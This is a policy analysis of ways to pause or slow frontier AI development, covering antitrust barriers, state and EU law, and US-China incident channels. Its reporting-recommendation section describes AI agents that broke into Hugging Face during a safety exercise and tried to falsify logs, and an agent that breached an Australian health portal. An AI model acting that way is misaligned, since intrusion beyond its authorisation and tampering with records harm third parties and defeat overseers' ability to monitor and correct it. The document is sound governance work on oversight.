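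1. **Parties.** This option binds every developer that signs it. It takes effect when the signatories include the developers of at least four of the five strongest models, from at least two countries.

2. **Covered activity.** During a pause, signatories may not train a model expected to cross the limit in clause 3, or use AI to direct research on improving capabilities. They may serve existing customers, fix security faults and carry out safety research that the auditor has approved in advance.

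3. **Trigger.** A pause begins if the shared auditor expects a model in training to score better than the equivalent of 0.70 on OpenAI's published scale. It also begins if embedded evaluators at any signatory find that AI chose the direction of a project that significantly improved its latest model.

4. **Action.** Every signatory stops the covered activity within 72 hours, for 90 days. Each month, it publishes what it has done to improve safety.

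5. **Verification.** Evaluators may inspect the records of every cluster of more than 1,000 chips and rerun a random sample of the work. Signatories report all purchases of advanced chips and protect staff who report a breach.

6. **Adjudicator.** Five people with no financial ties to any developer rule on disputes within ten days and publish their reasons. If they miss the deadline, the pause continues for up to 30 days, once only.

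7. **Breach.** A developer that breaks the pause has seven days to stop and to place any model it gained under the auditor's control. If it refuses, the adjudicator publishes the finding, the developer pays 5% of its annual revenue into a safety research fund, and the other signatories may resume work.

8. **Ending.** The pause ends when outside testers find that each developer's monitors catch at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts, and when staff can explain to independent auditors how they built their latest model. Until then, the adjudicator may renew the pause for 90 days at a time, up to 12 months in total. Only the signatories' governments may extend it further. The first training run afterwards may use no more computing power than the developer's largest earlier run, and the auditor must test the resulting model before a larger run begins.

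## Getting an option adopted by competing companies and rival states

Developers that adopted the option above would be promising their competitors to hold back new models. US courts treat some promises of this kind much like price-fixing, so a company's lawyers may reject the agreement before anyone discusses what would trigger it. Antitrust law does not stop two governments from agreeing to slow down, but they would have to trust each other. So far, the United States and China have agreed to do little more than talk and warn each other of incidents.

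### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because limiting output is a standard example of what the law forbids.

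Felstead supports this with a 1984 Supreme Court case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. The court said it would ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. But it examined the college sports association's limits on televised football more fully, because teams can't hold a league without agreeing on some things, and it still struck the limits down. Developers could also use the case to argue that a pause is impossible without cooperation, though a judge might answer that a pause, unlike a league, isn't a product customers want to buy.

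Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

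The antitrust risk depends on how the parties design the pause. Felstead assesses the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and one auditor are easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still hold back the others' models. The option at the end of the previous section includes commitments, notices and penalties. These make a pause credible, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

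Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If they proved that a pause by five developers had cost them $2 billion, the damages would be $6 billion. They could demand the whole sum from any one of the five, and that developer could not make the others pay a share. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the pause.

European law is even more explicit, as the EU's main treaty provision on cartels expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology. Both systems allow exemptions,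 but companies have to show that they qualify.

### Sharing findings without limiting output

Developers can share a lot of safety information without agreeing to limit what they build. For example, Anthropic could tell OpenAI that a training method taught a model to deceive its monitors, and OpenAI could decide alone whether to drop the method. A mutual promise to drop it would limit what both companies build. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

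Congress has drawn a similar line for joint research. A 1984 law, later extended, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the government in time can also limit its liability to actual damages. These protections generally do not cover a promise to stay out of other research. Five developers could therefore run a shared laboratory on monitoring AI agents with much less legal risk, but the law probably would not protect an agreement to stop their own work on better models.

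Sharing details about safety can reveal commercial plans. If a company discloses that its next model failed a sabotage test, rivals also learn that a new model is coming, and perhaps when. Companies could send such findings to an independent body, which would remove launch dates, prices and computing budgets before telling the others what went wrong.

### Routes to a lawful slowdown

Several routes would lower the antitrust risk, but the only one companies could start immediately binds them least. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

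| Route | Antitrust risk | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral commitments | Low if each company really decides alone | Immediate | Any company can drop its promise |
| Agency guidance | Lower from federal agencies, but not from states or customers | Months | It does not bind courts |
| Existing exemption for defence agreements | Low if the agreement qualifies | Months | Congress designed it largely to increase supply |
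| New exemption for safety agreements | Low within its terms | A year or more | It could shelter a cartel |
| Legal duty to stop at a threshold | Very low | A year or more | Legislators have to agree on the threshold |
| Government order | Very low for companies that merely obey | Days to weeks | A court or the next president may cancel it |

A unilateral commitment becomes legally risky when a company makes it conditional on what its competitors do. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only competitor to end a price war. Anthropic is now also a listed company, and if its chief executive told investors that it would delay a model provided OpenAI did the same, a lawyer could compare that to the Valassis call, although the subject would be safety and not price. It is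 safer to announce a wait that applies whatever competitors do, as Anthropic did with its 14 days.

The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Felstead reports that the two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions asked for protection for safety work. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and state in a letter whether it intends to sue. A favourable letter would reassure a company, but a customer could still sue.

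A law that requires developers to stop at a set threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Developers can generally lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint requests to government. If a company says antitrust law prevents it from slowing down, it is fair to ask what it has done to get a law passed.

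An order is faster than a law but needs a legal basis. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had given him no such power. The government does have some powers over AI companies, since export controls have already led Anthropic to suspend two models. Using those powers to halt research inside an American company would probably be challenged in court.

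### Keeping a cartel out of the exemption

Companies might use a new exemption to protect their profits. Leading developers could agree on a limit just above their own models, which newcomers would also face. They could then sell those models for longer at higher prices and describe the arrangement as a safety measure.

An agreement between competitors can look generous and still delay the work it is meant to speed up, as a case against American carmakers suggests. In the 1950s, the carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices, ostensibly to fight smog faster. The government took well over a decade to challenge the agreement. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the companies of using it to delay the devices, since no company had to fear that a rival would install a better one first. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

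Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government oversees, is an example of how such conditions can work. A federal official must chair the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and someone must keep a full transcript. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A pause would fit Section 708 awkwardly, because the section refers to preparedness programmes and expanding supply.

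An exemption for AI would need a few more conditions. Officials or an independent body should choose the threshold, so that the leading developers can't set it to suit themselves. The exemption should cover specific acts, such as stopping a training run, and never prices, customers or wages. It should last for months, not five years, and let smaller developers continue below the threshold. The FTC could compare prices before and during a pause. If the price of using existing models rose by 40% while costs stayed flat, that would be a good reason to open the transcripts, though it would not prove collusion, because scarcity alone can raise prices.

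### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese developer signed it. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. An external auditor could find that AI was directing the work on a company's next model, but would have no legal power to stop it.

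The president's signature would not protect the companies if they used the accord to agree on a pause. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that only approval in the form Congress had laid down could give them immunity. Altman hopes to discuss a perplexity limit with the other signatories under the accord, but they would still need one of the routes above before they promise each other anything.

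Congress has several proposals to choose from. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day if they deployed a model without taking part. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Amodei wants the law to require his 60-to-90-day waiting period for new models. Only Amodei's waiting period is aimed directly at automated AI research. As far as public records show, none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

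Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The president could also veto a bill that passed, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed any measure to control and suffocate the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A bill that requires incident notices is more likely to avoid a veto than one that stops a training run.

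### Which laws reach an unreleased model

Some state laws already cover models that a company uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these internal risks.

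California's emergency office therefore receives information that the public does not. But under the law, developers do not need anyone's permission to use a model for research. A developer could report that AI now directs most of its work, follow its own published plan and continue the research. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

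New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Courts could strike down both laws, or Congress could replace them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress adopted a weaker national rule that blocked state ones, companies might have to disclose less about internal models than they do now.

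The EU's AI Act covers internal models less clearly. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to an explanatory passage in the act, a company's own model should count as on the market if the company puts it into a product. This does not apply if the model's use is purely internal, is not essential to providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a developer's code could arguably be essential to the developer's products, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

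Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, a much larger threat than California's penalty. However, a developer that kept its most capable model out of every European product could claim that the AI Act does not apply to it. The EU Code of Practice partly addresses this, because its signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

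### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. During the Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. This was the easiest place to start because neither government loses anything when criminals cannot use a model.

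*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York in September, in talks that excluded chip export controls. Leaving out chips probably made the channel easier to accept, but chips are what inspectors would have to count if the two countries ever wanted to verify a slowdown. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the first AI dialogue between the two governments the same week.

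After Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments described nearly the same agreement in different words. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Both sides also announced a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, when asked about the American term, said only that China respected the choice.

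The difference in names is mostly harmless, but it could matter for recursive self-improvement. A government could avoid reporting an accident with a research agent by claiming that the agent was not superintelligent. The protocol should therefore list the kinds of system it covers and not rely on either label.

The leaders also described their aims differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the meeting that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi said AI development should always remain under human control. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that China's account of the talks also mentioned working together to prevent misuse and abuse. Xi's phrase is close to the red line that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. But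 a government can say "under human control" without accepting any limit on how its companies build models, and nobody has published a definition that both governments accept.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. His reported remarks do not commit either country to slowing down, and testing before release would miss models that a company uses only internally.

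### The November guardrails

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

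In September, Trump wanted to leave things as they were, but two months later he publicly favoured some guardrails agreed with China. On the day he met Xi, though, he also said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are very light, such as an exchange of testing methods, but hard to reconcile if they ever require an American company to stop work.

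Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, so an AI system's decision to fire at one boat might fall under the first phrase but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it.

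In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of force, if both governments confirm Bessent's version, but it does not cover AI research. An official who wanted to extend it could propose a similar commitment, such as "No AI system should begin training its successor without a human decision", and then ask what the human has to understand before deciding.

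Three days before the leaders met, the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Beijing could easily conclude that Washington wants to talk about safety while keeping China behind. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is still close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. By late November the leaders had gone slightly further than the September results, but only in words.

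### Graded responses instead of one red line

Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank close to the Chinese state, has proposed graded response levels instead of a fixed red line. Small signs of danger would lead to small steps, and greater danger to stronger ones. A fixed red line requires governments to agree in advance on the exact point at which AI becomes intolerable, and it triggers no response until a system reaches that point.

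The levels below are an illustration of how this could apply to recursive self-improvement, and are not Liu's own.

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI agent leaves its test environment but does no serious harm | Technical staff exchange a short notice within 72 hours |
| 2 | AI has chosen the direction of a major project to improve AI | The two agencies talk within 24 hours, and the developer explains who approved the work |
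| 3 | AI directs most of the work on a successor | Ministers talk, and the developer stops the project while independent experts examine it |
| 4 | Nobody can reliably stop the system, or it has reached critical military systems | The two leaders talk at once, and both countries halt similar work |

A scheme like this suits governments that disagree about the danger. An official who thinks full recursive self-improvement is decades away could accept level 1, which requires little, without admitting that level 4 is likely. The two countries would also practice handling minor incidents before a major one.

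Its weakness is that a government can always argue for the level below. A developer may also advance in steps that are each too small to count. Suppose a country moves up a level when AI's share of research effort grows by more than 25% between quarterly reports. If the share grew by 20% each quarter, it would more than double in a year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) without the country moving up a level. Each level should therefore depend on what AI is doing, not on how much has changed since the last report. A fixed limit is still useful at the top, because diplomats have no outcome they must refuse unless the forum names one as intolerable.

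### Who is missing from a bilateral channel

The United States and China can set up a channel faster than 190 governments can, and the strongest developers are in these two countries. But incidents can affect other countries too. VOA notes that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Under the September agreement, the United States might have had to decide whether to tell China, but the agreement contains no promise to tell Australia.

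A better rule exists for nuclear accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any state that an accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. China, the Soviet Union and the United States all signed it on the first day. An AI protocol could likewise require that any country whose systems are affected by an incident get the notice at the same time as the other superpower. Countries that might be affected could at least ask for this at the UN's Global Dialogue.

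The channel between the American and Chinese governments also leaves out developers, who will usually discover an incident first. Diplomats cannot pass on a warning that a company never gave them. Anyone can run a downloaded open-weight model, so an accident in Brazil might involve a Chinese model on American chips, and neither government could necessarily stop it. If the two governments classify everything they exchange, the public and the independent experts on whom a deliberative forum relies will learn nothing from the channel. The governments could publish an annual count of notices, by type and level, without revealing many secrets.

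### Following one recommendation

Suppose a deliberative forum recommends that developers notify a public authority within 72 hours if one of their AI systems acts outside its authorised environment, or if AI chooses the direction of a major project to improve its successors. This is one of the easier recommendations to adopt because it doesn't require developers to slow down or make promises to each other, but it could still stall at every stage.

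A company can adopt the reporting recommendation immediately. The board committee that the accord provides for could decide which events staff must report, and the external auditor could check whether they did. If the auditor found ten such events in a sample of records and the company had reported four, readers would know how well the system worked. The recommendation may stall within companies because lawyers fear that every notice will lead to a lawsuit. A vague notice ("an agent behaved unexpectedly") satisfies the lawyers but gives the authority almost no information, so the forum, rather than each company, should write the form.

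A statute would make the notice compulsory, but the incidents it covered would depend on its definition. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs. Much of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attempt to falsify logs might qualify, but a company could dispute that.

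The deadline's starting point also matters. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that they were probably its own. A 72-hour limit counted from that discovery would have run until 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. California's usual 15 days would have run until 4 August. No deadline helps much if a company does not notice what its own agents are doing, so a good law would also require companies to monitor their agents.

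Legislators would be tempted to drop the second half of the recommendation, because "AI chooses the direction of a project" invites arguments about the word "chooses", while an agent breaking into another company is easy to understand. The press could then report that Congress had adopted the forum's proposal, even though the part about recursive self-improvement was gone. To prevent this, the forum should publish a test case with each half and ask legislators whether their text would cover it. The case for the second half could be a project in which a model proposed forty ideas and a researcher approved one without understanding it.

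Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require major companies to report serious AI incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and provide technical staff. An AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is one likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

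A threshold based on harm would almost certainly miss the start of full recursive self-improvement, because AI can begin to direct the development of its successor without closing a hospital or taking down a website. It would look like a very productive week at one company. Reporting it would tell the rival government that the company had pulled ahead, so a government would have far more reason to stay silent about it than about an accident. The notice could therefore leave out how the system works and include only the fact that AI has taken over the direction of a project, the level the government assigns to it and who is in charge.

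Even an agreed protocol fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency. They could send each other an invented incident every month and record how long the reply takes. American and Soviet operators tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour.
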